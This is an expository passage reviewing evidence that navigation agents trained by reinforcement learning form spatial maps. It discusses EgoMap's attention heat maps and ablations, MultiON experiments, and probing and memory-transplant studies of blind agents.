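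Researchers have continued to use both approaches. The agent in *Seeing through Uncertainty* (2025) still feeds a rotated and cropped view of a global map to a GRU. In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, a robot navigates using depth sensors, an estimate of its own motion and a recurrent memory that has no grid for a researcher to draw.

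### When the agent mismeasures its own movement

EgoMap needs the agent's position to put an object in the right cell. Real robots estimate their position from wheel and sensor readings that contain errors, so Beeching and colleagues also trained agents with noisy measurements, multiplying each true movement by a random number that averaged 1. The errors carried over from step to step, as they would on a robot.

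They concluded that EgoMap keeps its advantage with noise of up to 10 per cent. Beeching's doctoral thesis, *Large-scale Automatic Learning of Autonomous Agent Behavior with Structured Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the full results, in which the advantage looks less robust. After a shorter training run of 320 million frames, EgoMap scored 0.702 without noise, 0.623 with 6 per cent noise and 0.568 with 10 per cent. The baseline scored 0.527, with a standard deviation of 0.047 between runs. So 10 per cent noise removed more than three-quarters of EgoMap's advantage, and the remainder was smaller than that standard deviation. With 20 per cent noise, EgoMap scored 0.537, about the same as the baseline.

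This kind of noise is also fairly mild, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a new random number is drawn at each step, an agent that takes 100 equal steps in a straight line at 10 per cent noise will typically misjudge the total distance by about one step, whereas a robot whose wheels always over-report by 10 per cent would be off by ten steps. The depth readings were perfect throughout, and Beeching left noisy depth to future work.

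Motion errors would also make the map harder to interpret. If the agent sees the sphere, wanders around and sees it again after its position estimate has drifted, it writes the sphere to a second cell. A picture of the map would then show two spheres, and a reader could not tell from the picture alone whether the maze has two spheres or the motion sensor was wrong.

### Built in or learned

Marza and colleagues describe this type of map as a network layer with no trainable parameters. Its cells can hold anything from whether a place is blocked to what kind of object stands there. In EgoMap, the fixed parts include the grid, the projection, the merging rule and the coordinates. Training shapes the 16 features for each patch, the queries and their temperature, the global read and the policy. Training can adjust the features because every step from image to action is differentiable, so the training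 algorithm can calculate how a small change in the perception module would have affected the agent's choice.

The objects' positions on the map therefore come largely from EgoMap's design rather than its training. Even if the perception module still had its random starting weights, a patch of blue sphere and a patch of grey wall would usually produce different vectors because their pixels differ, and the projection would put each vector in roughly the right cell. A picture of this untrained agent's map would probably show a distinct blob where the sphere stands.

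To find out what reward added, a researcher could place an object in the maze that has no bearing on the task but is as large and colourful as the sphere. If the sphere stands out from the walls much more than this object does after training, but not before, the features have probably come to reflect what matters for the task. This would not prove that the agent needs those features to remember, because the same perception module also supplies the GRU with the agent's current view. A feature may be in the map only because it helps the agent steer around things it can currently see.

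The design also limits what the map can hold about affordances. The perception module receives only the current image, so unless that image shows the agent's progress, the module produces the same vector for the blue sphere whether the agent has collected two items or three. That vector could encode "fourth in the order", since the order is the same in every maze, but not "safe to collect now", which the agent has to work out with the help of its flat memory.

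## What EgoMap's pictures and attention heat maps show

Beeching and colleagues examined the maps and attention of trained EgoMap agents during two episodes, one from Ordered k-item with six items and one from Find and Return. For several time-steps in each episode, they show the camera image, a PCA picture of the map, an attention heat map and the position returned by the attention read. They call the design "highly interpretable" and present the pictures as illustrating the agent's reasoning, which they relate to the objects and affordances of the task.

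### The blue sphere and the green totem

In the six-item episode, the agent sees a blue sphere at step 5, and EgoMap writes the sphere's features to the map. The sphere is the fourth item in the order, so the agent explores instead of collecting it. The agent collects the third item between steps 105 and 108. At step 108 and in the next picture, the attention heat map is bright at the sphere's stored location. By step 140, the sphere is in view again, and the heat map is no longer bright at that location.

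The change in attention between steps 105 and 108 is the most informative part, because the sphere's cell can hardly have changed in three steps. If the agent wasn't looking at the sphere, the cell stayed the same. If it was looking, three new views would still have left 73 per cent of the cell's old content. So the shift in attention must come almost entirely from the query. Collecting item three changed something the agent uses to form its query.

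It isn't clear how the agent tracks its progress. In Beeching and colleagues' formula for the attention read, the query depends on the current view and the global read, so the agent would have to infer its progress from what it sees and what the map contains. But they write that the agent's "controller network" produces the query, which suggests that the GRU is involved. The GRU could simply keep count, and the heat map would look the same.

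Beeching and colleagues explain the picture at step 140 by saying that the agent no longer needs to look up an item it can see. This is plausible, but attention weights always add up to 1, so the attention can't switch off and can only spread out or move elsewhere. The reward also gives the agent no reason to avoid a redundant lookup. The attention may have left the sphere because seeing it changed the query, whether or not the lookup had been useful.

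In the Find and Return episode, once the agent has found the red totem, it attends to the green totem's location on the map. But as with the indicator in Goal-Search, the green totem always marks the start, so the query could match the totem or anything else distinctive about the starting area.

In both episodes, attention shifts to a remembered object at about the time that object becomes the target, which suggests that the two are related. But the researchers selected these episodes and don't report how often the pattern occurs. They could have measured this without any new training by running the agent through the 64 test mazes and recording how much attention weight falls on the next item's cells before and after each collection.

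### Sixteen features in three colours

Each cell of EgoMap's map holds 16 features, but a PCA picture shows only three directions of variation. If all 16 features varied independently and by the same amount, those three would capture 3/16 of the variation, or about 19 per cent. Trained features are usually correlated, so the real share is probably higher, but Beeching and colleagues don't report it.

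The method also favours features that cover a lot of the map. A feature that is 1 in half of the 576 cells and 0 in the rest, as a wall feature might be, has a variance of 0.25. A feature that is 1 only in the sphere's cell has a variance of about 0.0017, and its value there would have to be about 12 to match the wall feature's variance. For an object that covers nine cells, a value of about 4 would be enough. The large totems of Find and Return are therefore much more likely to stand out than the small items in the other task. Cells the agent has never seen contain only zeros, so one of the three directions may do little more than separate the explored part of the maze from the rest.

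An item missing from a PCA picture may therefore still be in the map. The sphere is easiest to see at step 5, when the agent has filled only a small part of the map and few walls influence the PCA.

Comparing colours across time is risky too. The same colour means the same features at two time-steps only if both pictures use the same three directions, and Beeching and colleagues don't say whether theirs do. If they recalculated the directions for each picture, the sphere's cell could change colour between steps 105 and 108 just because the agent had seen more walls. A reader might easily mistake that change for a sign that the sphere had become safe to collect.

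### How much weight a bright cell has

A bright cell in a heat map may have nearly all of the attention or almost none of it. Beeching and colleagues don't give the temperatures behind their heat maps, but a simple calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how much they matter. Suppose that one of the 576 cells matches the query perfectly, with a cosine score of 1, and all the others score 0. The weight on the matching cell at temperature $\beta$ is

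$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 575}.$$

The table also gives the position the read would return if the matching cell were at (0.6, 0.4) relative to the agent and the map were centred on the agent.

| Temperature | Weight on the matching cell | Weight on each other cell | Returned position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.17% | (0.002, 0.001) |
| 5 | 21% | 0.14% | (0.12, 0.08) |
| 10 | 97% | 0.004% | (0.58, 0.39) |

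At temperature 10, the policy receives the sphere's features and nearly its exact position. At temperature 1, it receives an average of the whole map, to which the sphere contributes only a little. But if the colours run from the lowest weight to the highest, as they do by default in many plotting programs, all three heat maps are identical, with one bright cell on a dark background. If the colour scale started at zero, the background at temperature 1 would be about a third as bright as the matching cell.

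The returned position is a useful check because a value far from zero means the attention favoured one side of the map. Beeching and colleagues show this position next to each heat map, and it deserves more weight than the brightness of the spot.

### Training without the attention read

Beeching and colleagues also trained agents without some of EgoMap's parts and tested them on Find and Return. The table gives the average scores after 800 million steps, with the standard deviation between runs for the unseen mazes.

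| Agent | Training mazes | Unseen mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent baseline, no map | 0.668 | 0.662 ± 0.036 |
| EgoMap without the global read | 0.787 | 0.771 ± 0.029 |
| EgoMap without the attention read | 0.838 | 0.811 ± 0.013 |
| EgoMap without the learned temperature | 0.845 | 0.815 ± 0.019 |
| EgoMap without the returned position | 0.839 | 0.814 ± 0.008 |
| Full EgoMap | 0.847 | 0.814 ± 0.017 |
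| Full EgoMap, with a different similarity measure | 0.851 | 0.828 ± 0.011 |

When the attention read is the agent's only way to read the map, it raises the score on this task from 0.662 to 0.771. An agent with only the global read scores 0.811, and adding the attention read raises that by 0.003, which is much less than the variation between runs.

The temperature result fits this. Agents without a learned temperature scored 0.815 and did as well as the full agent. If their temperature was fixed at 1, no cell could get more than 1.3 per cent of the weight, so their attention could not focus sharply on one cell. A totem covers several cells, which would help somewhat, but success at Find and Return still doesn't seem to require the sharp lookup that the heat maps appear to show.

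The ablation shows that an agent can learn the task without an attention read, but it doesn't show whether the full agent, the one in the pictures, uses its attention read. The agent without attention had 800 million steps to learn to find the green totem through the global read. The full agent had both reads throughout and could have come to depend on either. The ablation compares the scores of two separately trained networks, which can earn the same score in different ways.

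To find that out, a researcher would have to interfere with the full agent after training. One way is to set all 576 attention weights to 1/576 when the agent finds the red totem. If the agent then got lost on the way back, it had been relying on the lookup. A more specific test would be to force the attention onto a cell on the opposite side of the maze and watch which way the agent sets off. Changing the attention weights is better than moving the totem's features within the map, because moved features would also reach the policy through the global read. Beeching and colleagues report neither test.

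The ablation also covers only Find and Return, where the agent has one place to remember. Attention might matter more with six items to tell apart. In scanned houses, *MultiON* found that map agents did about equally well with and without an attention read. This makes a large benefit from attention less likely, but those agents had at most three targets.

### Next target, safe to touch, or both

The pictures give reasonable evidence about object position. The map contains the sphere's features at a place determined by EgoMap's geometry, and the attention read gives that place more weight than others when the sphere is out of view.

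The evidence on affordances is much weaker. In Beeching and colleagues' Ordered k-item, only one item is safe to touch at any moment, and it is also the agent's next target. Attention on the sphere after step 108 could reflect either fact. Adding a harmless but worthless item would distinguish the two explanations. If attention spread to this item as well as the sphere, the query would probably be about safety, but if it went only to the sphere, the query would be about the target.

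The affordance matters most at step 5, when the agent has to leave the sphere alone. We can't learn how the agent did that from a bright spot on the sphere 100 steps later. The information that fourth items must be avoided for now could be anywhere in the network.

The pictures fit a fairly simple process. The items come in the same order in every maze, so training could attach a fixed query to each stage of the task. For example, the agent could learn to look up blue spheres once item three is gone. The sphere's location is new in each maze, so the agent would still have to record it and retrieve it at the right time. This might count as reasoning in a minimal sense, since it combines knowing which item comes next with knowing where that item is, but it doesn't require the agent to compare alternatives or plan a route.

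The agent's path between steps 108 and 140 would be better evidence than the heat map. If the agent walked almost straight to the sphere, past turnings it had no other reason to ignore, it would very likely be using a remembered location. Beeching and colleagues don't compare this path with the shortest one, or with the agent's path in a maze where it hadn't seen the sphere before.

### Maps with known contents

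*MultiON* tested what a map is good for by giving agents maps with chosen contents, rather than by interpreting features that an agent had learned. One map marked obstacles, another marked the coloured cylinders the agents had to find, and a third marked both. Each episode has a new sequence of cylinders, so an agent can't learn a fixed order as it can in Ordered k-item. The agent always knows the colour of the current target and has to declare each find, and one wrong declaration ends the episode.

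All agents had a camera, a depth sensor and a GRU, and trained for 40 million steps. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which the agents found every target. They had never seen the test houses before.

| Contents of the map | 1 target | 2 targets | 3 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62 | 24 | 10 |
| Obstacles | 66 | 34 | 16 |
| Objects | 94 | 82 | 59 |
| Obstacles and objects | 94 | 74 | 48 |
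| Obstacles and objects, revealed as the agent sees them | 83 | 64 | 37 |
| Obstacles and the current target only | 94 | 85 | 81 |
| Obstacles and objects, with the objects invisible in the house | 91 | 72 | 40 |

Object positions were far more useful to the agents than obstacle positions. The researchers suggest that an agent can avoid walls using its depth sensor, so a map of them adds little. The agent with both kinds of information did worse than the agent with objects alone. Knowing about obstacles can't itself be the cause, and the agent's training had not finished after 40 million steps. The scores therefore measure what agents learned to use in a limited time, and an agent with more training might make better use of the same map.

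For the agent with the full map, marking only the current target raised success with three targets from 48 to 81 per cent. The full map already included that target's location, but the agent had to pick the right cylinder out of three. EgoMap's attention appears to make the same kind of selection after item three. But when the map showed only what the agent had already seen, hiding the other objects hardly helped. Success with three targets went from 37 to 41 per cent with exact labels, and from 22 to 20 per cent for an agent that had to recognise the cylinders itself. These agents may have had more trouble finding the cylinders than choosing between them.

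The last row is the clearest evidence that the agent uses the map. The cylinders weren't in the house, so the agent could learn where to go only from the map, and it still did nearly as well as when it could see them. A researcher could test EgoMap in a similar way by making the blue sphere invisible but still collectable after step 5, then checking whether the agent still walks to the right spot after item three. The current view could no longer guide the agent to the sphere, although the GRU still might.

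*MultiON* also compares targets that an agent had seen earlier in the episode with targets that it hadn't. For the third target, an agent that projected learned image features onto a map succeeded 68 per cent of the time if it had seen the target before and 44 per cent if it hadn't. For an agent that stored predicted object categories, the figures were 69 and 44 per cent. The agent without a map scored 47 and 46 per cent, so the other agents' advantage on targets they had seen is probably due to memory, rather than to those targets being closer or less hidden. The EgoMap episodes lack this comparison, which is better evidence of whether agents use their maps than a heat map from a single run.

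The table's row for the agent whose map was revealed as it went along is slightly unreliable. Marza and colleagues later found a bug in *MultiON*'s code that sometimes gave this agent too much information. They say the bug had only a small effect on their own results.

### What later multi-object work found

In later experiments, Marza and colleagues also found that object positions are the most valuable content. They had agents learn to predict three things during training, and tested each separately. On validation houses, a map agent trained on reward alone found all three targets in 21.8 per cent of episodes. This rose to 22.4 per cent when the agent also learned to predict whether it had seen the current target, 27.3 per cent when it learned to predict the target's distance, and 40.2 per cent when it learned to predict the target's direction. With all three predictions it reached 49.2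 per cent, although these runs varied a lot.

*Multi-Object Navigation with dynamically learned neural implicit representations* (2022) describes an agent with two small networks that keep learning during the episode. One stores where objects are, and the other stores which places are free, blocked or unexplored. The object network raised success on test houses from 42.3 to 47.0 per cent. Adding the free-space network left success about the same, at 46.7 per cent. The paper's explanation is that a GRU can hold the layout of free space fairly well by itself but has more difficulty with object positions.

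Agents that scored well in *MultiON* had not necessarily learned a general way to read maps. In *MOPA*, Raychaudhuri, Campari and colleagues (2023) tested three of the *MultiON* agents in a different collection of scanned houses, with extra cylinders as distractors. With three targets, all three agents' success rates fell, from 10 to 27 per cent in the original houses to below 1 per cent in the new ones. Without the distractors, the rates were still only 1 to 4 per cent. A modular agent, which marks recognised objects on a map and passes their positions to a separately trained navigation network, scored 38 per cent in both collections.

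The modular design also makes failures easier to trace. When Raychaudhuri and colleagues gave a version of this agent perfect object labels, it succeeded in 81 per cent of episodes. With a trained detector, it succeeded in 52 per cent for cylinders and 29 per cent for everyday objects. Replacing the agent's map with exact object positions brought no further gain. So most of the loss came from errors in recognising objects, and very little from errors in storing their positions.

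Some newer robots have a lookup much like EgoMap's attention read, but their designers programmed how it affects the robot's movements. *One Map to Find Them All* (Busch, Homberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that stores image features that can be compared with text. To find a chair, the robot compares the word "chair" with every cell of its map by cosine similarity and uses the scores to choose where to go. A heat map of these scores therefore shows something the robot certainly uses. In EgoMap, the result of the lookup goes into a trained policy, which may or may not respond to it.

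Busch and colleagues also measured path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the robot's path, or zero if the robot fails. It rose from the first target to the third with their reusable map, and stayed about level for a competing system that rescores its map for each target. The two systems differ in other ways, so the map may not account for the whole difference. The same caution applies to *SuperNav-1.5* (2026), which reports an increase in success from 34 to 52 per cent on ordered multi-object tasks and describes this as consistent with the benefit of a persistent spatial memory.

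In *LifelongCrossNav*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect by wiping one system's map each time it found a target. The system searches multi-storey houses for three objects in turn. Wiping the map lowered success only from 36.6 to 36.0 per cent, while overall path efficiency fell from 12.4 to 11.5 per cent. The two versions performed identically on the first target, before any wipe, and differed on the later ones. Without its old map, the system could usually still find the next object by searching again, but it took a longer route.

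A benefit of this kind could easily fail to show up in the scores from EgoMap's ablation. The time penalty seems to apply to each frame, since the random agent's score of −0.21 equals exactly 2,100 penalties of 0.0001. An action lasts four frames, so it lowers the score by 0.0004. If the attention read saved the agent 25 actions on its way back to the green totem, the score would rise by only 0.01, less than the standard deviation between runs. The length of the return trip, with and without attention, would be a more sensitive measure than the score.

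## Blind agents: maps decoded from a memory with no map layout

In EgoMap and the Neural Map, the designers built the grid into the memory. A flat memory has no built-in grid, so any map it contains must have been learned in training. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans et al., 2023) looks for such a map in agents that have no camera, depth sensor or touch sensor. Whatever a decoder recovers from these agents' memories therefore can't be a leftover image of the walls.

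### Reaching a goal without sight

Each episode starts in an unfamiliar house with a goal at known coordinates, for example 8 metres ahead of the start and 3 metres to the right. At every time-step, the agent receives these coordinates, its exact position and heading relative to the start, its previous action and a signal that changes when it comes within half a metre of the goal. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. Its memory is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units and two values per unit, or 3,072 numbers in total.

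The agent can always work out the straight-line direction to the goal from these inputs, but they don't include the positions of the walls. If it tries to move forward and its position changes by less than 25 centimetres, something is in the way. The agent can learn the layout of the house only from these collisions and from the places it has walked through.

Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents for about 2 billion steps in scans of 483 buildings. The training reward increased as an agent got closer to the goal along the shortest walkable route, so it carried some information about the layout. In tests without any reward, the agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of 1,008 episodes in 18 buildings that were new to them.

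A success rate doesn't show how much an agent wandered on the way. To measure this, Wijmans and colleagues used the standard measure of path efficiency, success weighted by path length (SPL), which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) introduced. Each successful episode scores the shortest path's length divided by the length of the agent's path, each failure scores zero, and SPL is the average over all episodes. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary scores 50 per cent. So does an agent that takes the shortest path whenever it succeeds but fails half the time, as *SmallPlan* (2025) points out. SPL ignores time spent turning on the spot. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing scores between sets of episodes with very different path lengths, because a long path leaves more room for small deviations.

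The blind agents averaged 62.9 per cent with failures counted as zero, and about 66 per cent in successful episodes alone. Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a simple rule of heading for the goal and following the edge of any obstacle until the way is clear. The rule scored 46 per cent, even though the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each obstacle, which the blind agents had to guess. The best sighted agents the researchers knew of scored 84 per cent.

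The blind agents also tend to follow walls, but apparently only because they don't know the building. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single building, with coordinates fixed to that building, it took almost the shortest possible paths and scored 99 per cent. The network's weights could hold the layout of that one building, whereas an agent in a new building can hold the layout only in its memory.

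The agents seem to use information their memory holds from far back in the episode. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the memory to the most recent steps, performance improved as they raised the limit to about 1,000 steps. This test doesn't show what the agents remember from those earlier steps.

### Giving the memory to a second agent

To find out what the memory is useful for, Wijmans and colleagues gave one agent's memory to another. The first agent walks from the start to the goal. A second agent, the probe, then navigates from the same start to the same goal. It has the same sensors and the same type of network, but its memory begins with the 3,072 numbers that the first agent had on arrival. The researchers train the probe on many such episodes. No training signal goes back to the first agent, so it can't learn to store things for the probe's benefit.

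The test buildings are new to both agents, so anything the probe agent knows about a building at the start of an episode must come from the transplanted memory. The probe agent scored 85.0 per cent for path efficiency, slightly above the best sighted agents.

Part of this improvement does not come from the trained agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues also trained probe agents that started with an all-zero memory, and others that started with the memory of an untrained network. They produced the untrained memory by giving a network with random weights the observations from the trained agent's path. Probe agents that started with the trained agent's memory scored about 13 points higher than both controls, which puts the controls at roughly 72 per cent.

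| Starting memory of the probe agent | Path efficiency | Detour removal, start to goal | Detour removal, goal to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 72% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| From an untrained network | about 72% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| From the trained agent | 85.0% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

With an empty memory, the probe agent still did about nine points better than the first agent. Part of this gap exists because the researchers left out episodes in which the first agent never reached the goal, since these had no final memory to transplant. Leaving them out would raise the first agent's score to about 66 per cent. The other six points might come from the probe agent's separate training or its different starting direction. Whatever the reason, the transplanted memory contributed closer to 13 points than the 22 that separate the probe agent with that memory from the first agent.

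The untrained memory is a control for whether any recurrent network would be enough. It was no better than an empty memory, so the trained agent's memory is useful because of what the network learned to store, and not just because of the LSTM's design. The result could have been different, since Malegaonkar and colleagues found that probes could read a cue almost perfectly from the memories of untrained networks. A random network might also have retained useful traces of a walk through a house.

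Neither control used a trained agent's memory from a different building. If the probe agent depends on the layout, such a memory should give it no advantage and might even mislead it towards doorways that don't exist.

### Shortcuts and return trips

The last two columns of the table measure how much the probe agent cuts out the first agent's detours. Wijmans and colleagues averaged the distance from each point on the first agent's path to the nearest point on the probe agent's path, then subtracted the same average calculated from the probe agent's path to the first agent's. If the first agent walks into a dead end and out again while the probe agent goes straight past, the points in the dead end are far from the probe agent's path. Every point on the probe agent's path is still close to the first agent's, so the difference is large.

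The probe agent could save many steps by skipping detours. The researchers labelled 216 episodes by hand and found at least one detour in 62 per cent of them. The average detour lasted 101 steps.

Wijmans and colleagues also had probe agents start at the goal and return to the first agent's starting point. The probe agents did equally well in this direction, so the memory can't be just a list of actions to replay.

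The memory could still be a record of a route. Suppose it held only the positions of three doorways between the start and the goal. A probe agent could use these to walk efficiently in both directions and skip every detour.

Wijmans and colleagues argue that the memory holds more than the route, because the probe agents also cross places the first agent never visited. In episodes where the first agent was less efficient than average, the probe agent's path averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on return trips. Their example is a probe agent that cuts diagonally across a room after the first agent has walked along two of its sides. But 0.32 metres is not much more than one forward step, and a probe agent with an empty memory would also stray from the first agent's path. A better test would send the probe agent somewhere off the route, such as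 a room that the first agent entered and left early in the episode.

In one variant, the probe agent received no position or heading readings, so it had to keep track of where it was using only the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. It still often reached the goal on trips of up to 5 metres. The return trip was easier, partly because the probe agent started it facing the way the first agent had been going and could make progress just by turning round and walking forward.

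Whether this counts as a map depends on the definition. In an article from Georgia Tech, one of the universities behind the study, Wijmans said that "the result was mapping". He is right by the paper's definition, which covers any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. Wijmans and colleagues also mention a stricter definition of a cognitive map, which the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978. An animal with such a map could reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it was. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the agents have a map in this stricter sense.

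### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder, a type of probe with many layers, to turn the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory into a floor plan of 96 by 96 cells, each marked as free or blocked. The plan shows the simplest affordance, whether the agent can pass through a place. It is allocentric, and the decoder has to fill in only the cells within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent has been. The researchers trained the decoder on memories from 30 moments in each training episode, then tested it on the final memories of 5,000 episodes in unseen buildings.

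They scored the plans by intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ is the set of cells that the decoder marks as free and $B$ is the set that really are free, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The score is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is harsher than a simple percentage of correct cells. If both sets contain 100 cells and share 50, the union has 150 cells and the IoU is 33 per cent.

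Plans decoded from the trained agents' memories had an average IoU of 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for memories from untrained networks. For two regions of equal size, an IoU of 32.5 per cent means that about half of each region overlaps the other, and 12.5 per cent means that a little over a fifth does. The trained memories therefore contain more information that a decoder can use, but the typical decoded plan is rough.

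The decoded plans include some things the agent never experienced. When an agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as if the agent had been in a corridor. The blind agent might never have touched that second wall, but the decoder had trained on hundreds of buildings, where a long wall often has another one opposite. Wijmans and colleagues therefore describe the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for these predictions.

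The untrained memory is only a partial check on this. Its decoder could learn the same things about typical buildings but scored only 12.5 per cent, so that knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. Combined with the agent's path, it might explain much more. An agent can only walk on free floor, so a decoder that could recover the path could mark the cells along it as free and infer the walls on either side. If the trained memory stored the path more clearly than the untrained one, its floor plans would be better even if it stored no walls.

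To test whether the agent stores walls or the decoder infers them from the agent's path, one could train the same decoder on only the list of places the agent visited. Maps decoded from memory would count as evidence that the agent stores walls only if they were more accurate than maps decoded from the path. A high score from the path alone would suggest that most of the mapping happens in the decoder rather than in the agent.

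### Collisions and forgotten detours

There is more direct evidence that the agents keep track of walls. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect from the memory whether the agent's last action had ended in a collision, and it was right 98 per cent of the time. They then retrained the probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, to see how few of the memory's 3,072 numbers it needed. With only 10 of them, it was still right 96 per cent of the time.

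This is unusually tidy for a flat memory, where information is often spread over many units. The accuracy figures need a baseline. If one move in five ended in a collision, a probe that always predicted "no collision" would be right 80 per cent of the time. Detecting a collision also takes very little memory, because the agent only has to compare its new position with the previous one. The probe shows that the network detects collisions, which it would need to do to build a map, but not that it still remembers 200 steps later where the obstacle was.

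The researchers trained decoders to predict, from the agent's memory, where it had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the decoders received a memory from a different episode. More recent studies found similar information in other recurrent agents. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) decoded an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, and *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) found that a simulated drone's LSTM retained information that was no longer in the drone's current observation.

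Places the blind agents visited on a detour were harder to decode from their memory than places on the rest of the path. In one example, the researchers used a decoder to mark everywhere the agent had been, and the decoder's confidence dropped along the stretch where the agent had walked out and come back.

Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours, and that what it stores depends on its task. This makes sense for an agent with limited memory and one goal, which may benefit from remembering that a passage leads nowhere but no longer needs the passage's exact shape. The conclusion also fits the transplant, where the probe agent skips the detours. The memory could mark the passage as a dead end, or it could contain so little about the passage that the probe agent has no reason to go there.

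The decoder may cause some of the pattern. When a memory is vague about the past, a decoder trained to keep its average error low will guess a typical path, which makes steady progress towards the goal. That guess will be worst on detours, even if the agent remembers every part of its path equally badly. The researchers saw something similar when they decoded the *future*. Predictions for 10 steps ahead were better than chance, but predictions much further ahead were badly wrong when the agent was about to turn back. The agent presumably had no information that it would have to turn back, so its memory contained nothing about the turn to decode.

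Comparing detours with equally winding stretches that led towards the goal would help here. If decoding were poor only for the detours, selective forgetting would be the better explanation.

### Agents with depth cameras

Wijmans and colleagues also decoded floor plans from the memory of an existing agent with a depth camera. The results were mixed, even though an agent that can see has more to build a map from. By IoU, the plans from the trained agent's memory scored 40.1 per cent and those from an untrained network scored 42.9, so training seemed to have made the plans slightly worse. By balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on free cells and the accuracy on blocked cells, the trained agent's plans scored higher, at 61.8 per cent to 53.1.

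These measures can disagree because a decoder can earn a fair IoU without knowing anything about the building. Suppose 43 per cent of the cells are free and the decoder marks every cell as free. Its IoU for free cells is 43 per cent, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 per cent, because it gets all the free cells right and all the blocked cells wrong. The scores for the untrained memory are close to this. The trained memory probably did contain some information about the layout, then, but not enough for a convincing map. (The figures for blind and sighted agents aren't comparable with each other, because they come from different buildings.)

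The transplant couldn't answer this question because it relies on showing that a second agent can take a shorter path than the first, and agents with good vision already take nearly the shortest path.

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that an agent learns to build a map only if the task has no easier solution. A sighted agent can avoid walking into a table by looking, but a blind agent has to remember where the table was.

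*Learning with a Mole* (Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why training would favour the easier solution. The paper discusses an agent that learns by copying correct actions, but much the same reasoning applies to learning from reward. If the agent has already walked all the way round an obstacle and later heads straight for it, training corrects the action. The network could learn from this to avoid obstacles in its current view, or to avoid obstacles that it stored earlier. The first option needs information for only one step, so the network can then discard it and save memory. The first option is also easier to learn, because to improve what the agent stored 100 steps ago, the training signal has to pass back through 100 memory updates, and it tends to fade on the way.

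*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) gives this conjecture some support. Its LSTM agent, when given detailed visual input, behaved more as if it were searching by sight than following familiar paths. But Wijmans and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of sight, because their sighted agent had also trained on a smaller set of buildings. They note that it might store something sparser than a floor plan, such as which rooms connect to which, and fill in the details by looking. A decoder that has to draw every wall would do badly on such a memory, even if the memory were very useful to the agent. Sighted agents can still form maps. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) decoded maps of a robot's immediate surroundings from its memory.

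### What the transplant adds, and the problem of a new reader

IoU scores a decoded floor plan cell by cell, but a few cells can matter far more than the rest. If the decoder draws a wall across the only doorway, the IoU barely changes, but no route through the plan reaches the next room. Bono and colleagues decoded maps from the memories of several agents, then planned routes on those maps. Maps from an agent trained only by reinforcement learning had an IoU of 31.0 per cent, and 37.9 per cent of the routes succeeded. Maps from another agent, whose training had included passing its memory to a blind helper, had an IoU of only 19.8 per cent, but 66.5 per cent of the routes succeeded. The agents had walked different paths, and Bono and colleagues added in the 2024 version that this comparison is "speculative". Still, it is a good reason not to rank memories by how closely their decoded maps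 match the floor plan.

The transplant avoids this problem because it measures navigation directly. Nobody shows the probe agent a correct floor plan or decides in advance what form the information should take. If the probe agent skips a dead end that the first agent explored, the memory contained information useful for navigation. This is stronger evidence than a decoded map, and the comparison with the untrained memory strengthens it further.

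But the probe agent, which takes the shortcuts, is a new agent. Wijmans and colleagues trained its network by the same procedure as the first agent's to use the memories it received, so it could have learned to extract information that the first agent stored but never acted on. The transplant shows that useful spatial information is stored and that a newly trained agent can use it, but not that the first agent uses it. The first agent never faced the same problem, because its memory started empty in every episode and it never had to make the same trip twice.

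The best evidence about the first agent is therefore the less famous experiment in which the researchers limited its memory. In that experiment, the same network wrote and read the memory, and it did worse without its older experience. The lost memory might have contained a map of the walls, or something simpler, such as which way the agent had decided to go round an obstacle.

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes a set-up in which the same agent builds the memory and later uses it. Each time the agent reaches the goal of a maze, the researchers return it to the start without resetting its GRU memory. It takes shorter routes on later trips. No second network is involved, so the agent itself must be benefiting from the memory it kept. Unlike the blind agents, however, these agents trained on repeated trips, so they had an incentive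 to learn to reuse their memories.

For the blind agents, swapping memories in the middle of an episode would be more informative. An experimenter could build two versions of a building that differ only in whether one doorway is open, and let the agent bump into the closed doorway in the first version. Later in that episode, the experimenter would copy the agent's memory into the same agent at the same position in the second version, where the doorway is open and the agent has not yet tried it. If the agent goes the long way round, while an agent with its own memory walks through the doorway, the remembered obstacle is controlling its route.

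## Sighted agents and a physical robot: what probes recover

An agent with a camera receives a view at every time-step, and that view feeds into the same flat memory that researchers probe. If a probe decodes a wall from that memory, the agent may be remembering the wall or just seeing it. This ambiguity affects almost every result in studies of sighted agents, but doesn't arise with blind ones.

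### Drawing a flat memory over time

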